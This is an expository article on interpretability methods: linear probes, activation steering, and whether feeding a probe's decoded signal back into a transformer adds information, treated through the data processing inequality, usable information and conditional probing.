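# Feeding a Probe's Signal Back into a Neural Network: When It Helps and When It Adds Nothing

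## What does it mean for a signal to be present in a network, and to be fed back?

As a neural network turns an input into an output, the numbers it computes along the way often carry information that the output does not show. Researchers extract this information with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts some property from these numbers, such as the part of speech of a word or the correct answer to a question. When a probe finds the right answer to questions that the network gets wrong, researchers can try to correct the network by feeding it the probe's prediction, as extra numbers in the middle of its calculation, as words in its prompt, or as an additional input during training. This sometimes raises accuracy but often changes nothing. Explaining why requires some terms, most of them from research on the transformer, the design behind most current language models.

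### Inside a transformer

A language model's basic task is to predict the next *token*, which is a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. This is called left-to-right, or autoregressive, language modelling (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. The *hidden state* is the vector at one layer and one token position. Each layer has two parts. Attention combines information across positions, so the vector for one word can reflect an earlier word. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately.

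Neither part overwrites what came before. Each computes an update and adds it to the vector it received. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, write the hidden state $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

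leaving out some rescaling steps. At any depth, then, the hidden state equals the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. This running sum is the *residual stream*, a view of the transformer that goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It matters here because an experimenter can add a vector to the sum too, and the later layers will process it just as they process the output of any earlier layer.

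After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the hidden state $h$ with a stored vector $w_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary. The result, $h \cdot w_v$, is that token's *logit*, its score before the model chooses an output. In the simplest case, the model outputs the token with the highest logit. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls the table of stored vectors the *readout*.

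### Training and scoring a probe

Suppose a prompt contains the lines "lock: balance" and "mutex: queue", then some irrelevant text, and then "The task for lock is:". The right next token is "balance". The pairing is arbitrary, so the model can only get it from the prompt. This example comes from *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026), which uses it to illustrate the kind of information a coding agent has to track. An earlier paper, *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026), built a full task along these lines, with eight pairs in every prompt, 64 random tokens of interference, and new pairings each time.

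To train a probe on this task, the experimenter runs the model on many such prompts, saves the hidden state at the final token, and labels each saved vector with the right answer. The network's weights stay fixed throughout. The probe itself is

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b),$$

where $W$ and $b$ are the numbers to learn and $g$ turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Each possible answer has its own row of $W$, which amounts to a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe picks the answer with the highest score. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the tool to follow what happens from layer to layer, and found that classes became steadily easier to separate with depth.

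A probe with thousands of adjustable weights can fit a few hundred examples by chance, so it has to be scored on examples that were not used to fit it. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari divided 600 prompts into three equal parts. They fitted probes on the first, used the second to choose which layer to probe, and measured the reported accuracy on the third. Choosing the layer on separate prompts is easy to skip but important, because picking the layer with the best test score from tens of layers selects partly for luck.

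Accuracy also needs a baseline. The task has 25 possible answer words, so random guessing is right 4% of the time. A probe that detected only which eight answers appeared in the prompt, and not which item each belonged to, would reach 1/8, or 12.5%, so that is the fairer baseline. For a yes-or-no property, researchers often report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead. This is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Barez and colleagues also recommend training the same probe on random labels, because its success on the real labels means little if it does nearly as well on random ones.

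A property is *decodable* when a stated kind of probe recovers it from the hidden state above a stated baseline. The definition specifies both because, as Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers*, a probe's performance depends on the probe and its dataset as well as on the network. The choice of label can matter just as much. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent. A more powerful probe might find it, but the usual reason for caution, given in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*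 (2024), is that a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can memorise any labelling, and its score then reflects the probe rather than the network.

A successful linear probe shows that a property can be read linearly from the hidden state on the inputs tested. The property may still be a minor feature of the representation, and no later layer has to read it that way. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) show that a linear probe can read almost any smooth quantity from a wide enough network with random weights. In their simulation, about 100 random units were enough to recover two underlying variables almost perfectly. To test whether a representation is organised around some variables, they predict the hidden state from the variables. In DINOv3-B/16, a pretrained vision model, linear probes explained 88% of the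 variance in the positions of objects in a scene, while the positions explained only 18% of the variance in the model's internal vectors. Being able to read the property this way can be enough for a monitor that only has to raise an alarm, but feeding the signal back requires more.

### Present, usable, used

Suppose the model answers "queue" to the lock and mutex prompt, while a probe at a middle layer decodes the right answer, "balance". The right answer is *present* if the hidden state encodes it, whatever the later layers do with it, and the probe's result supports this. It is *usable* if the later layers, with their existing weights, could turn this information into the output "balance". It is *used* if it has a causal effect on the output in the network's normal operation. In that case, changing only the part of the hidden state that encodes the answer would change the output accordingly.

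Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) draw much the same distinctions across neuroscience, philosophy and computer science in *Use and usability*. In one of their examples, the signals leaving the retina carry the identity of the object in view, but extracting it takes a great deal of further processing, so whether the signals are usable depends on the processing downstream. Researchers often use a linear probe as a stand-in for that downstream processing. This shortcut is questionable in an artificial network, because they can examine the actual processing directly.

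The gap between what a probe can read and what the network can use is visible at the output, where the network's readout is simple. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model choosing between "is" and "are" compares two logits, so its choice depends only on how far the hidden state points along $w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}}$, the difference between the vectors stored for the two verbs. A probe can learn whatever direction best separates singular from plural. If that direction is at right angles to $w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}}$, the probe will succeed and the model will fail. He and colleagues observed this in Pythia-6.9B, an open language model with published snapshots from throughout its training. At step 512, the probe was close to perfect on simple agreement sentences while the model's own choices were still at chance, so the subject's number was present but the readout at that stage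 could not use it.

A network doesn't necessarily use a variable that can be decoded from it. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) states formally that a variable can be exactly recoverable from a representation even though the classifier built on that representation depends entirely on another variable. Setting the first variable to any value then leaves the output unchanged. In real networks, the mismatch tends to be partial. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested how well category relations could be linearly decoded in four models, and how well the directions found controlled the predicted words. In one model, Qwen3 14B, decoding often worked reasonably well but control was poor.

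The standard test for use, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), is to selectively remove or change the information and see whether the later computation changes as expected. If a large push along some direction changes the answer, the later layers respond to that direction. But as Ravulapalli and Chadha caution about their own experiments, this doesn't show that the undisturbed model relies on it, which is why the definition specifies "normal operation".

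### Ways of handing a signal back

*Re-injection* means giving a network, in explicit form, a signal decoded from its own hidden states. The most direct method is *additive injection*, which adds a vector to the hidden state at a chosen layer and position, then runs the remaining layers as usual. Two quite different experiments fit that description.

In *fixed-direction steering*, the experimenter adds the same vector for every input. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reviews the common methods. Activation Addition runs two contrasting prompts through the model and subtracts one hidden state from the other. Contrastive Activation Addition averages such differences over many pairs of prompts. Adding the resulting vector may make a model's answers more truthful or more cheerful overall, but because the vector is constant, it carries no information about the current prompt.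 A vector that pushes towards "balance" helps when the question concerns the lock and hurts when it concerns the mutex. A general "truthfulness" vector favours neither answer.

*Decoded-target injection* chooses the vector separately for each input, according to what the probe read there. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari first computed $\mu_c$, the average hidden state over training prompts whose right answer was $c$. For a new prompt, let $e$ be the model's own answer and $\hat{c}$ the probe's. They then added

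$$\alpha \, \lVert h \rVert \, \mathrm{unit}(\mu_{\hat{c}} - \mu_e)$$

to the hidden state, where "unit" rescales a vector to length one and $\alpha$ sets the size of the push relative to the hidden state itself (0.5 in their main experiments). If the model answers "queue" and the probe reads "balance", the push goes from the average "queue" state towards the average "balance" state. If the two agree, the vector is zero. The right answer to the new prompt enters nowhere, although right answers to other prompts went into the probe and the averages.

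Fixed-direction steering never supplies a decoded answer, so its failure to correct errors is only weak evidence about whether a decoded answer would correct them. Some methods adapt the direction to the input without using a probe to decode an answer. *IDEEA* (2026) picks a direction from a small set according to the current activation, for example by finding the nearest cluster of earlier activations. A direction that is good for reading a concept also may not be good for writing it. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes directions in the outputs of attention heads that identify a concept well but suppress it when added.

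*Prompt-level injection* puts the decoded signal into words. The experimenter writes "lock: balance" again just before the question and reruns the model, so the signal passes through every layer as ordinary text. In both this method and additive injection, the layers that receive the signal are a *frozen reader*. Their weights cannot change, so they can use the signal only if it arrives in a form they already respond to. The remaining option is to supply the decoded property as an extra feature during training. This makes the receiving layers a *trainable reader*, which can learn to respond to the feature but could also learn to get the same information from the hidden state without the feature.

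All of these interventions disturb the network, which can change its answers regardless of what is injected. A *random control* tests for this by repeating the injection with random or wrong content, at the same size or in the same format. A *gold-target control* injects the true label instead of the decoded one, to show the most that injecting at that site can achieve. If even the true label repairs few errors, a better probe will not make the method work.

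### The puzzle

A signal is *redundant* if it does not improve prediction or behaviour when the hidden state is already available. Any signal a probe decodes seems redundant, and feeding it back seems pointless, because the probe's only information about the input comes from the hidden state.

Yet models do give wrong answers while a probe reads the right one. Ravulapalli and colleagues tested probes on the prompts that each of 16 open models got wrong. In the 14 models with enough errors to measure, the probe beat the 12.5% baseline by an average of 19.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.1 to 29.6). The median probe accuracy on errors was 29%, so in a typical model the probe found the right answer for only a minority of errors. The highest accuracy was 65%, for OPT-1.3B. To check that the probes were not just picking out a recent word, the researchers kept the list of pairs the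 same and changed only the item in the question. The probe's answer followed the question at a rate averaging 37.1 points above the baseline. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes a similar gap for yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, measured as probe accuracy minus output accuracy on the same items.

A probe is an external decoder trained on labelled examples of this task, and the network's own readout had no such training, so the probe's success does not show that the model knew the answer and failed to say it. A wrong output also need not mean that the information was lost on the way. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a small counterexample, which can be adapted to the lock and the mutex. Suppose the logit for "balance" is always 0, and the logit for "queue" is −2 when "balance" is right and −1 when "queue" is right. The model will always answer "balance" and be wrong whenever the question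 is about the mutex, even though the correct answer can always be read from the "queue" logit. Injecting "queue" on those prompts would add no information to the hidden state, but it could still correct the output by raising the "queue" logit above zero.

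## Can anything computed from a hidden state add to that hidden state?

A probe's output tells nothing new to someone who has the whole hidden state, knows how hidden states relate to right answers and can carry out any calculation. This is a theorem, and it is the main reason to expect re-injection to change nothing. But the later layers of a network don't meet all these conditions, so re-injection could still help in several ways.

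### The data processing inequality

Let $Y$ be the right answer and $h$ the hidden state, both of which vary from prompt to prompt. The *entropy* $H(Y)$ measures, in bits, how uncertain the answer is before anyone looks at the hidden state, and $H(Y \mid h)$ measures the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference is the *mutual information*,

$$I(Y; h) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid h).$$

Now let $g(h)$ be the probe's output, whether a score, a list of probabilities or a single decoded word. The *data processing inequality* states that $I(Y; g(h)) \le I(Y; h)$. A calculation can lose information about $Y$ but cannot create any. Re-injection supplies $h$ and $g(h)$ together, and the chain rule splits their joint information in two:

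$$I(Y; h, g(h)) = I(Y; h) + I(Y; g(h) \mid h) = I(Y; h).$$

The second term is zero because $h$ already fixes $g(h)$. Suppose a hidden state leaves "balance" and "queue" equally likely. They are still equally likely after the probe outputs "balance", because it outputs "balance" every time that hidden state occurs. This is true however accurate the probe is, and whether or not it is linear.

The same inequality applies to the network's own steps. Ravulapalli and Chadha write it out for the end of a language model, where the final hidden state $R$ produces the candidate logits $S$, and the highest logit gives the answer $\hat{Y}$:

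$$H(Y \mid R) \le H(Y \mid S) \le H(Y \mid \hat{Y}).$$

Uncertainty about the right answer can never decrease along this chain. In their example of a model that always gives the same answer, all the information loss happens at the last step, where a set of scores becomes one word.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) applies this argument to BERT, a language model that reads a whole sentence at once and gives each word a vector that depends on its context. If no two sentences produce the same vectors, someone could in principle reconstruct a sentence from its vectors. The vectors then hold exactly as much information about grammar as the raw text does, so BERT's processing adds none.

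Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show how far real probes can fall short of an ideal one. They trained neural networks as probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages, using vectors from either BERT or fastText, a simpler system that gives a word the same vector wherever it appears. A word can be identified from its BERT vector, so its fastText vector is a function of its BERT vector and cannot be more informative. Yet in Turkish the probes left 0.36 bits of uncertainty with BERT and only 0.23 with fastText. Pimentel and colleagues attributed this to limited training data. The theorem still holds, but a function of the representation was easier to learn from than the representation itself. They suggested that research on probing should look for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction", which mutual information does not measure.

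### A linear signal and a linear reader

The simplest realistic reader computes a score $r \cdot h + b$, with weights $r$ and $b$ that training can adjust. Give it the probe's score $w \cdot h + c$ as an extra input, with weight $a$:

$$r \cdot h + b + a(w \cdot h + c) = (r + aw) \cdot h + (b + ac).$$

A linear reader that receives both $h$ and a linear probe's raw score still computes a linear function of $h$ alone. It could make the same predictions without the score, so the lowest loss it can reach stays the same. If the probe first turns its score into a yes-or-no decision, the new input is no longer linear in $h$, and a linear reader may gain from it.

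Additive injection works out much the same way. Suppose the experimenter adds a vector $u$, scaled by the probe's score and a strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha (w \cdot h)\, u = (I + \alpha u w^{\top})\, h.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $uw^{\top}$ is a matrix of rank one, meaning that its output always points along $u$. The determinant of the whole matrix is $1 + \alpha\, w \cdot u$. Unless $\alpha\, w \cdot u = -1$, the matrix is invertible, and anyone who knows $w$, $u$ and $\alpha$ can recover the original state:

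$$h = h' - \frac{\alpha\,(w \cdot h')}{1 + \alpha\, w \cdot u}\, u.$$

In the exceptional case, the injection maps $u$ to zero, so states that differ only along $u$ become identical. For example, if $w = u$ is a unit vector and $\alpha = -1$, the formula removes the hidden state's component along $w$, which is a standard way to delete a direction in an experiment. A linear injection can therefore destroy information but cannot add any. If the probe's score includes a constant $c$, the injection also adds the fixed vector $\alpha c u$. *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that adding a fixed vector is equivalent to changing a layer's bias.

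A small example makes the effect on the output concrete. Let the hidden state be $h = (2, -0.5)$, and let the model answer "yes" when its frozen reader $r = (0.1, 1)$ gives a positive score. The right answer is "yes", but

$$r \cdot h = 0.1 \times 2 + 1 \times (-0.5) = -0.3,$$

so the model answers "no". A probe with $w = (1, 0)$ reads only the first coordinate, gets 2, and is right. Now inject along $u = (1, 0)$ with $\alpha = 2$. This adds $2 \times 2 \times (1, 0) = (4, 0)$ to the state, which becomes $(6, -0.5)$, and the frozen reader's score rises to $0.6 - 0.5 = 0.1$. The model answers "yes".

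Retraining the reader's weights to $(0.3, 1)$ gives a score of $0.6 - 0.5 = 0.1$ on the original state, without injection. Injection and retraining give the same score on every other input too, because tripling the first coordinate has the same effect as tripling its weight. Since injection here only reweights the first coordinate, it helps if that coordinate should have had more weight on the prompts in question, and makes right answers wrong if not. It doesn't help a reader that already has the best weights for the task.

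Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, use the same algebra to remove injection from a running model. Their probe scores a concept with a quadratic function, $f(x) = x^{\top} W_p x + w_p \cdot x + b_p$, and they push the activation $x$ in the direction that raises the score fastest:

$$x + \alpha \nabla f(x) = (I + 2\alpha W_p)\, x + \alpha w_p.$$

The push is different for every input, but the formula is still a matrix times $x$ plus a constant, so they can multiply it into the neighbouring weights in advance and save the result as an ordinary model. They also prove that for any smooth score other than a polynomial of degree two or less, the push has to be computed afresh each time the model runs. If the two classes follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance, the best $W_p$ is zero, which leaves fixed-direction steering.

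The decoded-target injection of Ravulapalli and colleagues falls outside this class. Its vector jumps whenever the decoded word changes, and its size depends on the length of $h$, so no fixed change to one linear layer reproduces it. But the decoded word still contains no information that was not already in $h$.

### Where the equivalence stops being exact

In a transformer, a stack of layers reads the hidden state after the injection, and each layer normalises it before using it. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) describes the two common methods geometrically. RMSNorm rescales every vector to length $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the coordinates, then does the same. Both then apply learned adjustments. Both methods divide by a length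 that depends on the vector, so no fixed matrix can perform either one.

Normalisation changes the effect of the injection in the example. RMSNorm turns the original state $(2, -0.5)$ into about $(1.37, -0.34)$ and the injected state $(6, -0.5)$ into about $(1.41, -0.12)$. After normalisation, the injection increases the first coordinate by only 3% instead of tripling it, and shrinks the second by about two-thirds. The frozen reader's score still changes sign, from −0.21 to 0.02. The retrained reader $(0.3, 1)$ scores 0.07 on the normalised original state, so the two methods give the same sign but no longer the same score.

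*Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) analyses the same effect in video generators, where one very large coordinate inflates the divisor and shrinks all the others. Normalisation also limits what injection can do. As $\alpha$ grows, the normalised state approaches the direction of $u$ alone, so increasing $\alpha$ further mostly suppresses everything else in the hidden state. Even without normalisation, stronger steering is not always better. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove for a simplified model that most tokens' probabilities rise and then fall as the strength increases.

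Normalisation can also matter in practice. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model for mathematics, a steering vector trained at layer 24 did worse than one trained at layer 25. Inserting the layer-24 vector just after layer 25's first normalisation step made it do as well as the layer-25 vector, according to *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025).

In one case, normalisation makes a decoded signal new to the next layer. A probe on the raw residual stream can use the length of the hidden state, but the next layer receives only the rescaled version. Gupta and colleagues note that the learned adjustments cannot restore what the rescaling removed, because they are the same for all vectors. In the seven models they measured, normalisation cut the variation in length by a factor of 10 to 100. If a property affected only the length, an injection could encode it as a direction, which the next layer can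 use. The data processing inequality still holds, because the raw hidden state already contained the property.

The residual stream is another complication, because it carries an injected vector to every later layer, and changing one layer's weights does not reproduce that. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified block that outputs $x + W_2F(x)$, where $x$ passes through unchanged and $F(x)$ is the MLP's internal result. Retraining $W_2$ changes only the second term. A linear edit after the block multiplies the whole sum, so it changes both terms. In general, neither can reproduce the other, although small edits to activations and to weights have much the same effect when the injection site is well chosen. The paper's trained activation edits came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, on average, while adjusting 0.04%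 as many parameters. Editing activations can therefore improve a model substantially by changing how it processes information it already has.

Even for a single linear reader, an extra input can matter during training. *Ridge* regularisation adds a penalty to the loss proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Suppose the best predictions need a weight of 0.3 on the first coordinate, which contributes $0.3^2 = 0.09$ to that sum. If the probe's score enters as a second copy of that coordinate, the reader can put 0.15 on each copy, which contributes only $2 \times 0.15^2 = 0.045$. If the experimenter also multiplies the copy by $k$, the original 0.09 can fall by a factor of $1 + k^2$. When training examples are scarce, this smaller penalty on the probe's direction can improve the predictions, because the probe has already picked out a direction that matters. With ample data and no penalty,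 the advantage disappears.

### Usable information

Mutual information cannot register any of these gains, because it assumes a reader without limits. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the limits into the definition. They start from a set $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed readers, such as all linear classifiers. Each reader $f$ turns an input $x$ into a probability distribution over answers, and the set must also allow for ignoring the input and giving a fixed distribution. The lowest average loss within the set is

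$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right],$$

and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the same quantity when the readers get no input. The *$\mathcal{V}$-information* is the reduction in loss that the input makes possible:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. With linear regression, it is the variance of $Y$ multiplied by $R^2$, the share of variance explained.

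Computation can raise $\mathcal{V}$-information. Suppose a hidden state has two independent coordinates, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the right answer is "yes" when they match and "no" when they don't. The state determines the answer, so the mutual information is one bit. But a linear classifier minimizes its expected loss by giving each answer 50% probability every time, so the $\mathcal{V}$-information for linear classifiers is zero. Multiplying the coordinates gives +1 for every "yes" and −1 for every "no", and a linear classifier can get the full bit from this product.

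Xu and colleagues describe such gains as a violation of the data processing inequality. That wording is misleading because, as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, the calculation creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. In Xu and colleagues' own example, an encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with the message's topic, but a reader who cannot break the code can use only the plain text. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) apply this to language models in *Conditional probing*. Replacing each sentence with a unique number would preserve all its mutual information with any property, yet BERT's vectors are clearly more useful. They conclude, against Pimentel and colleagues, that measuring mutual information was never the goal of probing.

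Whether a decoded signal is redundant therefore depends on the reader. The raw score of a linear probe adds exactly zero $\mathcal{V}$-information for a trainable linear reader. For a frozen reader, $\mathcal{V}$ contains only that reader and the fixed predictions the definition requires, and an injection can raise $\mathcal{V}$-information even when it is invertible. In the example with $h = (2, -0.5)$, if a logistic function turns the frozen reader's score into a probability, the injection lowers the loss on that input from 1.23 to 0.93 bits.

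$\mathcal{V}$-information is defined by the best reader in the set, so it still does not account for how many labelled examples it would take to find that reader. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) defines a version of mutual information for a reader that learns from limited data, and proves that this quantity does not obey the data processing inequality. This fits the Turkish result, where the probes did better with a function of BERT's vectors than with the vectors themselves.

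### Four ways re-injection can still help

A frozen reader may give the decoded direction too little weight, as in the worked example. Injection then compensates for the poor weights, and retraining the reader could also fix them. If the model answers wrongly when the probe is correct, that does not prove that low weight is the cause. Ravulapalli and colleagues measured how strongly the model's output responds to small changes along the direction that encodes the right pairing, and found that the response was no weaker on prompts the model got wrong than on prompts it got right. If low weight explains those errors, the weight is probably low on all prompts, and the model errs when competing signals happen to be strong.

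The probe's weights can also carry knowledge from labels that the network never saw. Mutual information doesn't account for this knowledge because it measures what an ideal reader could learn from a hidden state, and such a reader already knows how hidden states relate to answers. For their injection experiments, Ravulapalli and colleagues used about 800 labelled prompts per model to fit the probe and choose its layer. Because the pairings changed with every prompt, these labels showed where each answer word tends to lie in the space of hidden states, but not the answer to a test prompt. Any improvement that comes from this information is due to supervision, and a fair comparison would give the same labels to another method, such as fine-tuning a few of the model's weights.

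Re-injection may deliver the signal to a layer or position that lacked it. In a model that reads from left to right, the hidden state at "lock: balance" cannot depend on a question that comes later, so an answer decoded at the final token and inserted at that earlier position would be new there. An experimenter can also read a signal at a late layer and supply it to an early one on a second run, where it may be new. By Pimentel and colleagues' uniqueness argument, though, the final token's state may identify the whole prompt soon after the first attention layer, so an early layer at that position usually lacks only a usable form of the answer. The injected vector can also include information that does not come from the probe. The vector that Ravulapalli and colleagues add also depends on the model's own answer, which the later layers computed partly from other positions.

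Finally, the network may benefit from more computation. A transformer applies a fixed number of layers to each token, and rerunning it with the decoded answer in the prompt lets it apply those layers again, starting from the result of the first pass. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory of information for readers with limited computing time. One result concerns pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random seed into a long string. The string contains no more Shannon information than the seed, but it looks almost entirely random to any reader with realistic computing time. What counts as information therefore depends on how much computation the reader can do. Finzi and colleagues suggest that the difference between a network of fixed depth and one that can write out intermediate steps may matter in a similar way. An experimenter can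 test for this effect by rerunning the model with no decoded content, or with a random control. If accuracy rises just as much, the extra computation explains the improvement.

### Outputting the probe's own answer

In each of these cases, the experimenter has a working probe before injecting anything. The simplest way to use it is to output its answer and skip the injection. Every study of re-injection needs this *probe-alone baseline*, measured with the same probe on the same test prompts. In the worked example, the probe's score of 2 already gives "yes", and the injection is an indirect way to make the frozen reader output the same answer.

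Outputting the probe's answer directly can be a hard baseline to beat. In one experiment, Ravulapalli and Chadha tested the final version of Pythia-1.4B on prompts with six pairs each. The model answered 61.0% correctly, while the probe decoded the right answer on 97.2% of all prompts and on 95.3% of those the model got wrong. Using the probe's answer instead of the model's would therefore raise accuracy by 36 percentage points. If an injection raised the model's accuracy to 90%, the model would still be less accurate than the probe.

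For decoded-target injection, it is possible to work out when the injected model can do better than its probe. If the probe and the model agree, the injection is zero and the answer stands. If they disagree and the push succeeds, the output becomes the probe's answer. So if every push succeeds, the injected model gives the probe's answer on every prompt, and the two accuracies are identical. A difference can arise only where pushes fail. Setting aside pushes that produce some third answer,

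$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{injected}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{probe}} = P(\text{push fails, model right}) - P(\text{push fails, probe right}),$$

where both probabilities refer to prompts on which the probe and the model disagree.

Suppose that in 100 prompts, only the probe is right on 45 and only the model is right on 5. If pushing the model toward the probe's answer fails on 3 of the 45 and on 4 of the 5, the injected model beats the probe by one prompt. Even that small gain requires the later layers to be much harder to push away from a right answer than from a wrong one. This would be interesting because it would mean the later layers were combining the decoded signal with other evidence. But a simple rule that picks the more confident of the two answers, the probe's or the model's, might do as well, so the comparison should include that rule too.

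Ravulapalli and colleagues report their models' accuracy with injection, without it, and with random and gold-target controls, but they don't report the probe's own accuracy on those prompts. The controls support their claim that the direction of the injection matters, but do not show that injecting the decoded answer was better than outputting it.

The baseline must be different when the decoded property is not itself the answer. After "The keys to the cabinet", a probe can decode "plural", but it cannot continue the sentence. Injection could do more than the probe here, because the later layers can combine the subject's number with everything else in the sentence. The fair comparison is a rule that applies the decoded property directly, such as choosing "are" over "is" whenever the probe decodes a plural, and leaves the rest of the model's output unchanged.

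## How can one test whether a decoded signal is redundant?

If a signal is redundant, a predictor that already has the hidden state should gain nothing from it. Researchers can test this by training a predictor on the hidden state with and without the signal, then comparing the results on new examples. They can use the same method to measure what the hidden state adds to inputs that are easier to obtain, such as the prompt text or the model's logits.

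### Conditional probing

To judge a representation $\phi(X)$ against a simpler baseline $B$, researchers often train a separate probe on each and subtract the scores. Hewitt and colleagues call this *baselined probing*:

$$\mathrm{Perf}(\phi(X)) - \mathrm{Perf}(B).$$

Baselined probing penalises a representation for lacking information the baseline already has. Suppose a text has 100 words, of which 90 have only one possible part of speech and 10 are equally likely to be nouns or verbs. A baseline probe that sees only which word it is gets the 90 right and about half of the 10, for 95%. Now take a representation that marks each ambiguous word as a noun or verb and is blank for the others. A probe on this representation gets the 10 right and has to guess the other 90. If it guesses 30 of them correctly, it scores 40%. Baselined probing subtracts the baseline's 95% and gives the representation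 −55 points, even though it holds exactly the information the baseline lacks.

*Conditional probing* removes the penalty by giving the baseline to both probes:

$$\mathrm{Perf}([B; \phi(X)]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B; \mathbf{0}]).$$

The brackets denote concatenation, and $\mathbf{0}$ is zero padding. In the example, the joint probe reaches 100% and the difference is +5 points. If the score is the negative log loss, the difference estimates conditional $\mathcal{V}$-information, which is how much usable information $\phi(X)$ adds to $B$ for a chosen class of probes.

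Hewitt and colleagues applied both methods to ELMo, an older language model with a layer of fixed word vectors and two layers that use context. For parts of speech, baselined probing gave 0.20 bits for the first context layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent decline was therefore in information that the fixed word vectors already supplied.

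### What a feature adds to a hidden state

To test a signal $s$ for redundancy, the experimenter makes the hidden state $h$ the baseline:

$$\mathrm{Perf}([h; s]) - \mathrm{Perf}([h; \mathbf{0}]).$$

If $s$ is the raw score of a linear probe on the same hidden state, and the new probe is also linear, the difference is zero given ample data, because $s$ is a linear function of the hidden state the new probe already receives. The test is worth running when $s$ comes from a nonlinear probe, from another layer or position, or from outside the network.

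Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, ran this test with features of the text. They studied Qwen3-32B acting as a customer service agent that calls functions in a simulated shop. One call might look up a user, and a later call might use that user's ID to find an order. A linear probe predicted from the hidden states at two calls whether the earlier call's result supplied an argument of the later one. It reached an AUROC of 0.869 on 1,129 pairs of calls. A decoder using 36 surface features, covering overlapping text, function names and the positions of the calls, reached 0.830. Adding those features to the hidden-state probe raised its score by only 0.001.

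This result applies only to those 36 features, not to the whole text. Sun and Kazakov made their labels by searching for pieces of one call's output in another call's arguments. A feature computed with the same search should predict the labels almost perfectly, so adding it to the hidden states should greatly improve the prediction.

*Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard, 2025) used linear probes to estimate how far a model had got through its written reasoning, on a ten-step scale from start to finish. Some probes received only the hidden state at the current token, while others also received hidden states from the end of the question. The extra input lowered accuracy at all three depths in all three models, by 0.3 to 1.1 percentage points. The best probe's accuracy, on Qwen3-4B, fell from 35.9% to 34.8%. On reasoning traces longer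 than any in training, the extra input sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it. Attention had already given the current token access to the question, so its hidden state plausibly already held whatever was useful. The label was also the token's position divided by the total length, and the researchers caution that their probes may have relied on position and typical length rather than any signal of actual progress.

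An ideal predictor can ignore useless inputs, so extra information should never make its predictions worse. When adding inputs lowers accuracy, the cause is the fitting. In Sun and Kazakov, five numbers describing the positions of the two calls gave an AUROC of 0.792, and adding hidden states from a copy of the network with random weights lowered it to 0.738. The thousands of unhelpful columns made the position features harder to learn from, and the same effect can hide a small real gain.

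The imbalance can also make a useful signal look redundant. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that used 24,576 hidden dimensions and a handful of surface features to predict whether a model's answer would be correct. On the first 170 questions, the probe put 0.011% of its weight on the surface features and scored about the same as a probe on hidden states alone. With so many more dimensions than questions, a probe can fit the training labels without the surface features, whether or not they would help on new questions. Sun and Kazakov's gain of 0.001 may be too low for the same reason.

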